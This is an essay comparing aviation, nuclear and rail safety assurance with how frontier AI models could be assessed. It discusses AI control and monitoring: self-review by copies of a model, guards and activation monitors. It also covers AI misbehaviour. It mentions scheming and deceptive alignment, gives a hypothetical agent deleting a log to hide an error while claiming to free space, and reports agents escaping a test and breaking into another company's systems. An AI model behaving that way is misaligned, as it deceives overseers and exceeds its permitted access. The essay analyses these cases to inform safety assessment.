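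The figure for catastrophic failures grew out of British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Regulators assumed one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed roughly 10% of these accidents to the aircraft's systems. That set a limit of one in 10 million hours for all catastrophic system failures combined. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard to check the total against this limit was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 potential catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, which is one in a billion hours.

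Regulators could do this calculation because they had an accident record and could estimate a plausible maximum for the number of ways an aircraft's systems might destroy it. Frontier AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, and nobody knows how many ways a model might lead to one. A regulator could still copy the figure of one in a billion, but it would have no total allowable risk to divide and no list of failures to divide it among.

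In addition to the numerical target, the FAA requires that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates it to be. A design that meets the target can still fall short if experience indicates that the failure can happen. In rail, the Office of Rail and Road uses the same figure, one failure in a billion operating hours, but only for electronic functions whose failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths. The target does not cover purely mechanical equipment or the railway as a whole.

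### Design basis events

Nuclear engineers also have to decide which outside events a plant must survive. A design basis event is a justified worst case, such as the largest credible tsunami. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers use these events to bound an infinite set of possibilities. If a sea wall can hold back a ten-metre wave, nobody needs a separate analysis of a five-metre one.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets out how this works in its consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). Designers normally include any internal fault that they expect more often than about once in 100,000 years. For natural hazards, they choose an event with a yearly chance of between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. They then assume that it coincides with the worst single failure in the safety equipment and the worst permitted combination of other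 items out for maintenance. They must also check for a "cliff edge", where a slightly larger event would have far worse consequences.

This method depends on ranking events by size. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that events involving AI may vary along so many dimensions that it is hard to list enough of them for adequate coverage. An engineer can name the worst case for an AI agent confined to an isolated computer, but a general-purpose model has no single worst case. It might give a patient dangerous advice or write faulty code that thousands of companies copy, and protection against one would do little about the other. Deliberate attacks, for which nuclear regulators define a separate design basis threat, add further dimensions.

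### A fault tree with two channels

Nuclear engineers combine these worst-case studies with estimates of probability. The Office for Nuclear Regulation describes probabilistic safety analysis as a way to derive numerical estimates of risk from a logical model of the plant. Engineers use event trees to work forward from an initial fault, with a branch for each safety system that might work or fail. They use fault trees to work backward from a failure to its causes. In EDF Energy's *Level 1 PSA*, part of the safety case for the British version of the EPR reactor, fault trees supply the failure probabilities of safety systems. The result is a frequency of core damage per reactor per year.

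Suppose a reactor has two shutdown channels, either of which can stop the chain reaction alone. The top event in the fault tree is a failure to shut down on demand, which happens only if both channels fail. Each channel depends on a relay. According to past records, relays of this type fail unnoticed about once in 3.65 million hours. Technicians test each relay every 730 hours, or about once a month, so a failed relay goes undetected for 365 hours on average. The chance that a channel has failed when it is needed is therefore 365 divided by 3.65 million, or one in 10,000.

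Engineers can measure that failure rate. A thousand relays running for ten years would produce about 24 failures, enough for a reasonable estimate. Physics supplies other parts of the model, such as how quickly the core would heat up after a failed shutdown and the fuel's melting point.

If the channels fail independently, the chance that both fail together is one in 10,000 multiplied by itself, or one in 100 million. But suppose that 10% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a fire or a manufacturing fault in the whole batch of relays. Engineers call this common-cause failure. If *p* is the probability that one channel fails and *β* is the shared fraction, then:

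P(both fail) ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)^2

With *p* at one in 10,000 and *β* at 10%, the shared causes contribute one in 100,000, and independent failures add less than one in 100 million. The total is about one in 100,000, a thousand times worse than the first estimate. A third identical channel would barely reduce it, because the shared causes would disable that channel too. ONR warns that common-cause failure limits a system's reliability, however many duplicate channels it has.

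This can change an assessor's verdict. Suppose the reactor needs an emergency shutdown once every ten years and each failed shutdown would kill at least 100 people. Engineers would expect such an accident once in a billion years if the channels were fully independent, but once in a million years with the shared causes. ONR considers a site's total risk of such accidents unacceptable if it exceeds one in 100,000 a year, and its inspectors stop seeking improvements below one in 10 million. The one-in-a-billion estimate is well below both levels, but the one-in-a-million estimate falls between them, so inspectors could still press the operator to do more.

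The FAA is stricter about shared causes and counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. Its examples of shared causes include a leaking fluid, a lost power supply, a sensor that feeds several systems and a mistake in the original requirements.

### An AI model checked by a copy of itself

AI developers use redundancy too. For instance, one copy of a model may write a program while another copy reviews it for security flaws. Suppose the first copy introduces a serious flaw in one task out of 100, and the second misses one out of 100 flaws that engineers planted in a test. Multiplying the two rates suggests that a flaw will get through in one task out of 10,000.

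However, both copies have the same weights and therefore the same misconceptions. If the model wrongly treats a certain command as safe, it may use the command as author and approve it as reviewer. If such misconceptions cause 10% of the flaws in the author's work and the reviewer misses all of that 10%, a flaw gets through in about one task out of 900. If they cause half the flaws, one gets through in about one task out of 200.

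For relays, engineers can base the shared fraction on experience with similar equipment. The AI developer would have to measure it using the model's own mistakes, because planted flaws may not match the ones the model misses. The developer would also have to repeat the measurement for different kinds of work and after each round of training.

Review by a second copy of the model can still catch slips that the first made by chance, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. But under the FAA's rule, an assessor would treat the author and reviewer as one component until the developer had shown that they fail independently, so the developer could not rely on the pair alone to prevent a catastrophe.

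Using another company's model as the reviewer would remove some of the shared causes, although both models may have learned from much of the same text. Bloomfield and Rushby think independently developed components probably increase safety significantly, but they expect a smaller gain in confidence because it is very difficult to work out how much the second component helps in a particular case. An assessor can more easily credit a check that works in a wholly different way, such as a firewall that blocks the finished program from reaching the internet.

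### What rail's acceptance principles could rest on

Railway developers can often show that a risk is acceptable without calculating probabilities, by following a code of practice or matching a reference system with a good record. For frontier AI, these options would cover only some of the hazards.

Existing cybersecurity standards could serve as codes of practice for parts of an AI system that resemble other computer systems, such as the servers that store a model's weights. Dangerous behaviour by the model is harder to cover with existing standards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that frontier AI lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not fill this gap, because it contains no design rules that experience has shown to keep a model safe.

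A reference system needs a measured safety record. The Office of Rail and Road expects the proposer to know how many unsafe failures have occurred, how many of the items are in use and how many hours a day they run. A company that hosts an AI model can count its conversations precisely, but it knows much less about how many led to harm, because the harm happens elsewhere and people may never connect it with the model. A bank that uses a coding assistant for one type of program could build a useful record by logging faults, but an assessor could learn little from it about rare catastrophes.

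The most serious hazards would therefore need explicit risk estimation. Under the Office of Rail and Road's guidance, a small change in the assumptions must not lead to significantly different safety requirements. Estimates of AI risk could easily fail this test. If experts put the yearly chance of a model causing an accident with 100 deaths between one in 1,000 and one in 10 million, the top of that range would be 100 times the nuclear regulator's unacceptable level, while at the bottom its inspectors would stop asking for improvements.

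### When the possible harm has no limit

Risk estimates usually multiply the probability of a harm by its severity. Feakins and colleagues point out that if deploying an AI model carried even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, and multiplying it by any probability above zero would still give infinity. A safeguard that cut the chance of catastrophe from one in 1,000 to one in a billion would leave the product unchanged, so the calculation could not justify installing it.

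An assessor could try to avoid this by counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today. A one-in-a-billion yearly chance of killing everyone then gives an average of eight deaths a year. At one in a million the average is 8,000, and at one in 1,000 it is eight million. Nobody can measure the probability precisely enough to choose between these figures, so the calculation adds little to the original guess. Averaging also equates eight separate deaths a year with a tiny chance of extinction, although a society can recover from those deaths but not from extinction.

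British safety law instead requires operators to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which ONR treats as interchangeable with "so far as is reasonably practicable" in the rail rules. A company must adopt a further safety measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. For example, a railway would not have to spend £100 million to prevent one sprained ankle a decade, but it would almost certainly have to install a £10,000 barrier that would probably save a life.

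Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP eases the problem of infinite severity, because the party responsible for the risk might deploy the system once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is more manageable for AI developers, who can compare the costs and benefits of a particular filter or access restriction without first estimating the total risk from the model. But if the harm is infinite, so is the value of making it slightly less likely, and no cost could be disproportionate. A developer that applied the rule literally would keep adding safeguards for ever and never release the model. ALARP works for railways and reactors because their accidents cause finite harm and because engineers have accepted good practice to start from.

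Nuclear regulation also sets a limit on risk that applies even when the ALARP test is met. ONR's framework treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable. AI has no agreed limit, so a developer could take every practicable precaution and still impose an intolerable risk. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that deciding what is tolerable is a social and political matter that depends partly on who bears the risk and who benefits. Britain developed its approach after a public inquiry into nuclear safety, whereas an AI company that set its own limit would be accepting a risk on behalf of people who had no say.

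Two other parts of the nuclear guidance suit AI better because they rely less on multiplication. For accidents that would release a large amount of radioactivity, or release it before protective measures could take effect, ONR wants designers to show that the sequence of events is physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. Its inspectors may also focus on the hazard itself when the hazard is high or the risk is uncertain. For an AI model, this would mean putting more priority on removing a dangerous ability than on estimating how often it will cause harm.

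### Aircraft software has no failure rate either

Airliners depend on software that has no failure rate in the ordinary sense, so asking AI developers for one may seem unfair. Software does not wear out as a relay does. A programming mistake is present from the start and causes trouble whenever the conditions that trigger it arise. The FAA accepts that engineers cannot exhaustively test complex systems, either because they cannot identify every state or because they would have to run an impractical number of tests.

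Manufacturers use development assurance instead, which means validating the requirements and verifying the design against them. The worse the effects of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work must be. The FAA recognises DO-178, an industry document, as guidance for software. Several other industries use safety integrity levels. As Feakins and colleagues explain, engineers assess the risk, then set a target level and work out how much the safety measures must reduce the risk. Carmakers have their own version in ISO 26262. For software in nuclear safety systems, ONR looks for good production methods and independent assessment. If engineers cannot show that one system is reliable enough, they may add another that uses different technology.

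The comparison weakens any claim that AI must be unsafe to approve just because nobody can measure its failure rate. The FAA does without numbers in other areas too. It considers numerical estimates of crew error infeasible at present, and it exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from its probability rules because too many factors determine how an evacuation unfolds. Manufacturers must instead include particular design features or demonstrate the equipment's reliability. A regulator could treat some AI hazards the same way, for example by requiring that an AI agent never has permission to delete backups of the files it works on.

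But to choose a level of rigour, engineers have to know what happens when the software fails. The FAA gives the example of a system that warns pilots of windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction. The software may be complex, but its possible failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and the loss of the ability to predict windshear. Engineers can work out how each would affect a flight. A general-purpose model has no such short list of failures, so engineers have no sound basis for choosing its level of rigour.

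The FAA has kept its numerical values since Concorde because aircraft that meet them and use fail-safe design have proved acceptably safe in service. No comparable experience shows that a certain level of care in training and testing a frontier model keeps serious failures below a certain rate.

Some AI companies have introduced their own levels, including Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. Feakins and colleagues see them as a possible counterpart to integrity levels and propose industry standards for the hazards these levels cover. The resemblance is currently limited. Integrity levels depend on the consequences of failure in a known system, and industry standards specify the work each level requires. The AI levels depend on what a model can do, and each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge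 that engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels.

### Attempts to model AI hazards

Some researchers have tried to adapt the older methods directly. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) sets out a process with a workbook to guide the assessor. The assessor looks for hazards by examining different aspects of the AI system and sampling from the range of possible harms. For each hazard, the assessor traces the chains of causes and consequences and uses them to estimate the risk. The process also includes methods for handling uncertainty and recording the reasons for each judgement.

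That record would let a second assessor find and challenge a weak assumption. Sampling is less reassuring, because it can reveal hazards but can't show that the list of hazards is complete. Aircraft engineers can go through every function of the aircraft and ask what would happen if that function failed, but an assessor of a general-purpose model has no full list of functions and has to rely on judgement for many of the probabilities.

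SaferAI, a French non-profit, also works on quantitative models of AI risk. A simple invented case shows both the appeal and the difficulty of such models. Suppose 100 electricity companies let AI agents adjust their control software, and each agent makes 1,000 important changes a year. One change in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, the companies' checks miss one error in 100, and one missed error in ten causes a major blackout. Multiplying these figures gives 0.1 blackouts a year, or one every ten years.

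The companies can count the changes, but the error rate, the miss rate and the chance of a blackout are estimates. If each estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the true rate could be anywhere from one blackout in 10,000 years to 100 a year. If the mistakes in the estimates are unrelated, they will probably partly offset each other. A typical combined error would then be a factor of about 54 in either direction (10 raised to the square root of 3), which gives a range from one blackout in 540 years to about five a year.

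This range is too wide for an assessor to compare usefully with a safety target. But the companies can use the calculation to find which measurements would help most. For instance, they could insert faults into a copy of the control software and count how many their checks catch. Nuclear designers use probabilistic analysis in a similar way. ONR expects them to understand and justify any type of accident or plant feature that contributes a disproportionate share of the total risk, about a tenth or more. EDF Energy says probabilistic studies helped shape the EPR's systems during design.

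Feakins and colleagues instead use a structured argument that does not produce a total probability. Its main claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under this claim, they address two hazardous events, which are the model providing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons capabilities, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each event, they set out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and cite published research as evidence.

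They criticise earlier AI safety cases for concentrating on tests of the finished model. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one part of the safety case. Their weapons example therefore begins with the training data. Developers cannot remove all the dangerous information because there is too much data to filter perfectly, so they train the model to refuse harmful requests and add further protection. Someone then has to accept the remaining risk and any side effects of the training, such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

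An assessor could follow this argument and see where a control was missing. It is less clear what would count as a hazard. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with badly specified goals becomes hazardous only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, or earlier, and who should decide. The evidence also doesn't link test results to actual harm. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of unintended goals, from over 10% to under 1%. A model that schemed in 1% of a million similar tasks would do so 10,000 times, and an assessor would still need to know how many of those cases could end in disaster.

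## Judging learned behaviour that cannot be traced to a design

Regulators accept airliner software without a measured failure rate because assessors can inspect how engineers built it. They can trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check that code. Nobody writes a frontier model's behaviour line by line, so its assessor has to rely much more on how the model behaves in tests.

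### What assessors of ordinary software inspect

Suppose an airliner needs an alarm that sounds when the aircraft strays more than 300 feet from its selected altitude, unless the crew has silenced the alarm or lowered the landing gear. Engineers number this requirement, break it into more detailed ones, and record which lines of code implement each one and which tests check it. The record gives the assessor traceability, the ability to follow a requirement to its code and tests and back. The assessor can then find requirements that were never implemented, as well as code that no requirement calls for, which the engineers must justify or delete.

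Engineers write the tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code those tests run. If the tests never run a line, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the program can never reach that line. DO-178C, the current edition of aviation's software guidance, calls for more coverage as the effects of a failure get worse. If a failure would be major, the tests must run every statement. If it would be hazardous, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. If it would be catastrophic, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change that decision's outcome by itself.

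The alarm depends on three conditions: the aircraft is off its altitude, nobody has silenced the alarm, and the gear is up. These can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough. In one test, all three conditions hold and the alarm sounds. In each of the other three, a different condition fails and the alarm stays silent. For a decision of this kind with *n* conditions, engineers need *n* + 1 tests instead of the 2^*n* needed to cover every combination. Ten conditions take 11 tests instead of 1,024, and an assessor can check the list in a few minutes.

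Code review and static analysis catch other mistakes. A reviewer may notice that a programmer used metres where the requirement meant feet. A static analysis tool can prove that a program never divides by zero, even for inputs that nobody tested. This evidence gives the assessor reasons to expect the software to behave in untested situations as it did in tested ones. Bloomfield and Rushby make the general point that testing is not enough, because engineers also need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety depends on.

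### Weights have no requirements behind them

The code that runs a language model is fairly short. It multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed pattern, and an assessor could trace it like any other program. But a single question to the model runs almost every line, so statement coverage is close to 100% after one test, and the assessor still knows almost nothing about how the model behaves.

The model's behaviour comes from its weights. Training sets them through many small adjustments that reduce the model's errors on examples or raise its score on tasks, and no engineer chooses a particular weight to meet a particular requirement. The developer therefore has no list to give an assessor of the weights that stop the model from explaining how to make a nerve agent. Counting how many of the network's units become active during testing is a poor substitute for coverage, because the units have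 no stated purpose. An inactive unit is not evidence of a missing requirement, and there is no correct value to compare an active unit with.

Developers write down how they want their models to behave, and assessors can test a model against such a document. But the document affects the weights only through training, and nobody can trace a rule in it to the weights that implement it. The FAA's roadmap for AI safety attributes the difficulty to a lack of engineering principles for systems that gain their abilities through learning instead of design. A report on AI published by ONR describes a "lack of traceability of design intent" and warns that tests may miss edge cases.

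### Three billion hours without a failure

An assessor who cannot inspect a design could ask for more tests. Statistics sets a limit on what they can establish. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, its chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

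After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. By the same reasoning, it would take about three billion failure-free hours to show that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That is about 340,000 years of continuous operation for a single system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running at once.

Two papers from 1993 established this limit for safety-critical software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* showed that redundancy does not remove the limit, because proving that separately written programs fail independently would take a similar amount of testing. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* showed that, if an assessor starts with no other evidence, a system that has run for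 1,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing.

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once and quickly collect a million test conversations. If none of the million fails, the failure rate is probably below three in a million. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would still allow up to 300 failures a day. This may be acceptable if the failures are rude replies, but it would be far too many if each one gave someone a working recipe for a weapon.

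Someone also has to judge whether each conversation was a failure. An aircraft's altitude alarm either sounds or stays silent, but markers may miss a flaw in a long computer program or a piece of medical advice. If they notice only a fraction *d* of failures, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*dn*). For a million conversations and markers who catch one failure in ten, it rises from three in a million to 30 in a million. The developer often does not know *d*.

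The bound also holds only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real conversations involve languages or tools that the tests left out. The tests don't measure how often the model fails in that 1%, so even a billion trials cannot rule out an overall failure rate of about 1%. Repetition causes a similar error, because an assessor may learn little more from a million prompts generated by changing the names in 1,000 templates than from 1,000 prompts. Trials resemble real use even less when attackers search for the inputs most likely to cause a failure, or when models can detect tests.

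A few thousand hours of testing cannot by themselves justify a claim about a billion hours for aircraft either, but aircraft assessors can also use knowledge of the design, which an assessor of a frontier model does not have.

### Guards around an untrusted component

Bloomfield and Rushby would have engineers treat the model as an untrusted black box and build protection around it, rather than seek high confidence in the learned component. They call this "safe use of AI", in contrast to "safe AI", the attempt to make the model itself trustworthy. They regard aligning an opaque model as intractable. Their dependability perspective relies instead on guards and defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection. A guard is a simple, separately assured component that checks or limits what a less trusted component does.

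A guard can be much simpler than the system it protects because it does not need a model of how that system makes decisions. It only has to keep the system inside what Bloomfield and Rushby call a viability domain, a region of operation in which the system is safe. A reactor protection system, for example, monitors a few quantities, such as pressure, temperature and coolant flow, without a detailed model of the core.

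Imagine that a neural network drives a train, and a conventional braking program calculates the stopping distance from the train's speed and the gradient, then applies the brakes if the train would otherwise pass a red signal. Suppose the network approaches a red signal too fast once in 1,000 hours, and the braking program fails to stop the train once in a million such events. Multiplying the two rates gives one overrun in a billion hours. Engineers could support the network's figure with about 3,000 hours of failure-free driving. The braking program's figure would take three million failure-free trials, which is feasible in simulation, and its code would be short enough to trace and review line by line.

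This is the strongest argument for the dependability position, because the hardest claim is then about a component that assessors already know how to judge, rather than one that nobody can inspect. Common-cause failure could still make the real failure rate far worse, for example if the guard and the network take the train's speed from the same faulty sensor.

Some guards need abilities that only machine learning provides, such as recognising a person on the track so that the train can be stopped. Bloomfield and Rushby accept learned guards in such cases, provided the guards differ from the main system, and would add further layers to protect them. Engineers can also make a learned guard's task easier by limiting it to narrow conditions, such as one camera position in daylight. A train also has a safe state, since it can nearly always stop. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its guard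 must hand control to something else that can fly the aircraft.

Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of these methods in the company and government AI safety frameworks they examined. The frameworks relied on weak evidence such as red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They also relied on adjusting the model itself to reduce risk, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

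Bloomfield and Rushby make a partial exception for "guaranteed safe" AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds through its Safeguarded AI programme. This approach combines a formal statement of what counts as safe, a model of the world, and a verifier that checks the AI system's behaviour against both. They object that it leaves out hazard analysis and the validation of requirements, the step that failed on the 737 MAX.

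### An agent whose work is hard to check

The neural network only drives the train, and its guard can detect what is unsafe by calculating a distance. There is seldom such a simple safety test for a general-purpose agent, a model that uses a computer for many kinds of task.

Ordinary software can check some of an agent's work. If the agent draws up a railway timetable, a short program can confirm that no two trains occupy the same section of track at once, however the agent arrived at the answer. This is the ideal case for a guard, because checking a timetable for collisions is much easier than finding a good one. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest running several copies of a model on slightly different inputs to look for bias. A bank, for instance, could submit loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name and see whether the recommendations differ.

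Suppose a hospital asks the agent to rewrite the software that schedules its operating theatres. Tests can confirm that the new program handles last month's bookings. But checking that it has no security holes and will cope with a staff shortage next winter may require a reviewer who understands the program about as well as someone who could have written it. If the hospital instead asks the agent which wards to close, people may disagree about what counts as a correct answer.

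A guard can limit an agent's actions without judging its work. The hospital could give the agent a copy of the scheduling software, deny it access to patient records and require a member of staff to install the result. An assessor can inspect these permissions in the conventional way, and they rule out some accidents, such as the agent deleting the live database. They do not protect against a subtle fault in the finished program, because the hospital wants to install it. Limits on actions also do little when the harm comes from information that a user can read and use elsewhere, such as instructions for making a pathogen.

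The hospital could use another model to check the agent's program. Bloomfield and Rushby call for research on AI checkers that are diverse and "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". Demonstrating this is hard because the checker is also a learned component. The assessor has to establish its reliability mainly by testing, with the same 3/*n* limit and the same trouble marking the results.

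The dependability position therefore works for an agent to the extent that engineers can state what it must not do in terms a simple program can check. They can do this fairly well for an agent confined to an isolated computer, but only in part for one with access to a company's email, code and bank account. Each permission that makes the agent more useful also adds to what the guards have to check. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote for systems "only a little more powerful" than those of 2025. Their reasons for distrusting the model apply equally to stronger agents, but the actions of those agents will be harder for a program to check.

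### Machine learning in the cockpit

Aviation regulators have started to work out how to approve learned components with narrow functions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It keeps the usual requirements-based method for the aircraft system as a whole and proposes "learning assurance" for the part that learns from data.

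Under learning assurance, developers must show with adequate confidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to data it has not seen, and stay reliable when conditions vary. Much of the evidence concerns whether the data is correctly labelled, complete and representative. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it. Because the weights cannot be traced to requirements, the assessor examines how the developer made the component.

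"Complete" and "representative" have meaning only relative to a set of conditions. EASA therefore asks developers to define an operational domain for the whole system and an operational design domain for the learned component. For example, the developer of a camera system that helps pilots find the runway might limit it to daylight and define ranges for visibility, runway width, approach angle and distance. Dividing each of the four ranges into five bands gives 625 combinations. The developer can count the images in each combination, collect more where there are few, and test the system on fresh images from the same domain. The 3/*n* bound is then useful because the trials resemble the permitted use. A conventional program can switch the system off when the aircraft leaves the domain.

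The method becomes unworkable as the number of conditions grows. Twenty variables with five bands each would give about 95 trillion combinations, and nobody can list the variables that describe everything people might ask a general-purpose model to do.

Defining the domain is hard even for narrow systems. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA offers only limited guidance on turning assumptions about an aircraft's operation into evidence about a learned component. Defining the two domains and keeping them traceable to the neural network remains a key challenge. This approach traces operating conditions to the data and to the network as a whole, but not to individual weights.

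EASA is also cautious about where it would allow machine learning. It classifies applications by their authority. At Level 1 the AI assists a person who makes the decisions, at Level 2 it can act under a person's full oversight, and at Level 3 it has full authority, with remote monitoring or none. The 2024 paper covers only the first two levels. EASA would initially refuse components trained on labelled data in the two most critical classes of aircraft software, where failure could have catastrophic or hazardous effects. It would accept components that learn from unlabelled data only in a class associated with minor effects. Its reasons were limited operational experience and immature methods.

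The formal rules are still in draft. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and, according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), includes both supervised and unsupervised learning. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by September. That month, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that a second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) had released a draft third issue of the concept paper in June, adding Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concluded that the field needs new standards, regulations and testing methods.

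An airline could try to follow the same route with a general-purpose model by restricting its use. If the model only summarised maintenance records for one type of aircraft, the airline could collect representative records and test the summaries. But learning assurance also covers the training data and the learning process, which are controlled by the model's developer and were not chosen with maintenance records in mind. The airline might do better to have an engineer check every summary against the original record, since EASA suggests that an AI tool may not need its own qualification if its output is fully and independently verified. These checks would take up much of the time the model was meant to save.

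### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a trained model to find out how they produce its behaviour. A full explanation would give assessors something like a design to inspect. Anthropic's interpretability team pursued that goal for years by splitting networks into parts that people could understand and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey) announced that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering (Smith et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

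Lindsey also gives a more urgent reason for the change. Developers catch much bad behaviour by reading what a model writes, including its written reasoning, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes while working on a task.

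Anthropic has trained Claude to translate some of this internal activity into readable text. Suppose an agent deletes a log file and writes that it is freeing disk space, while the translation mentions hiding an error. This gives an investigator a lead, but the translation could be wrong, so the investigator still needs to check whether the log recorded an error. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this type in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

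An assessor can put more weight on a search that finds a problem than on one that finds nothing, because the tool may have missed a problem that is there. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little". A confirmed case of concealed reasoning can be what safety engineers call a defeater, a doubt that undermines a step of a safety case unless the developer answers it.

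Developers could make clean findings more informative by measuring how often a tool misses problems they have planted. Suppose a model acts unsafely in one task out of 10,000, and a monitor catches 90% of those cases while raising a false alarm on 1% of normal tasks. In a million tasks, it would catch 90 unsafe acts, miss ten and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Staff would have to check more than 100 alarms for each real case they found. An assessor could credit this monitor with a tenfold reduction in unnoticed unsafe acts, provided the planted problems resembled the real ones. The UK's AI Security Institute is cautious about such assumptions, and its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

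Outside assessors also need access that developers do not routinely give. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR could not question the main model involved. To use interpretability in a case like this, investigators would need the developer to preserve the exact model and let them run it with access to its activations.

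## Review times and release cycles

Investigators from METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI, whereas British nuclear inspectors expect to spend about four years assessing a reactor design. The Office for Nuclear Regulation gives indicative times of 12 months for initiation, 12 for the fundamental assessment and 24 for the detailed assessment, if the requesting party submits good documents on time. Past assessments took about that long or longer. The UK EPR took from 2007 to 2012, the UK ABWR from 2013 to 2017 and the UK HPR1000 from 2017 to 2022.

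AI developers replace their best models much faster than this. The table compares some of Anthropic's release dates with the timeline of a hypothetical nuclear-style assessment that began the day Claude Opus 4 came out.

| Date | Anthropic release | Progress of the imaginary assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Step 1 begins |
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Step 1, third month |
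| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Step 1, seventh month |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Step 1, ninth month |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, for selected users | Step 1, eleventh month |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Step 2, first month |

The assessment would end in May 2029. In December 2026 the inspectors would be just over halfway through step 2 and would not yet have started on the detailed evidence, although Anthropic had already superseded the model several times.

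A four-year assessment takes up about 7% of the working life of a reactor that runs for 60 years. An AI model may be its developer's best for ten weeks or so, and 7% of that is about five days. Outside testers can already get longer than that. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the technical report released with the model), Apollo Research received an early version on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch. Apollo decided that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had allowed six months for testing GPT-4 but was giving some testers of a forthcoming model less than a week.

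An assessor needs as long to understand a model that will be obsolete within months as one that will be used for a decade.

### Too little time, a short-lived verdict and a late start

Speed weakens an assessment in three ways, and they need different remedies.

Assessors run out of time to examine the model. A tester with enough computers can run a month of automated tests in a day, but other work has to happen in sequence. A tester notices something odd, asks the developer about it, waits for an answer, designs an experiment and then finds that the result raises another question. If each round takes a week, a tester with 12 days completes only one. The nuclear regulator likewise says that the length of an assessment depends partly on how responsive the requesting party is to questions.

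Even a thorough assessment can lose much of its value if a stronger model soon appears. Suppose a model remains its developer's most capable for 70 days. If assessors publish their review 28 days after the model's release, it describes the developer's strongest model for the next 42 days. If they take 70 days, the review is already out of date when they publish it.

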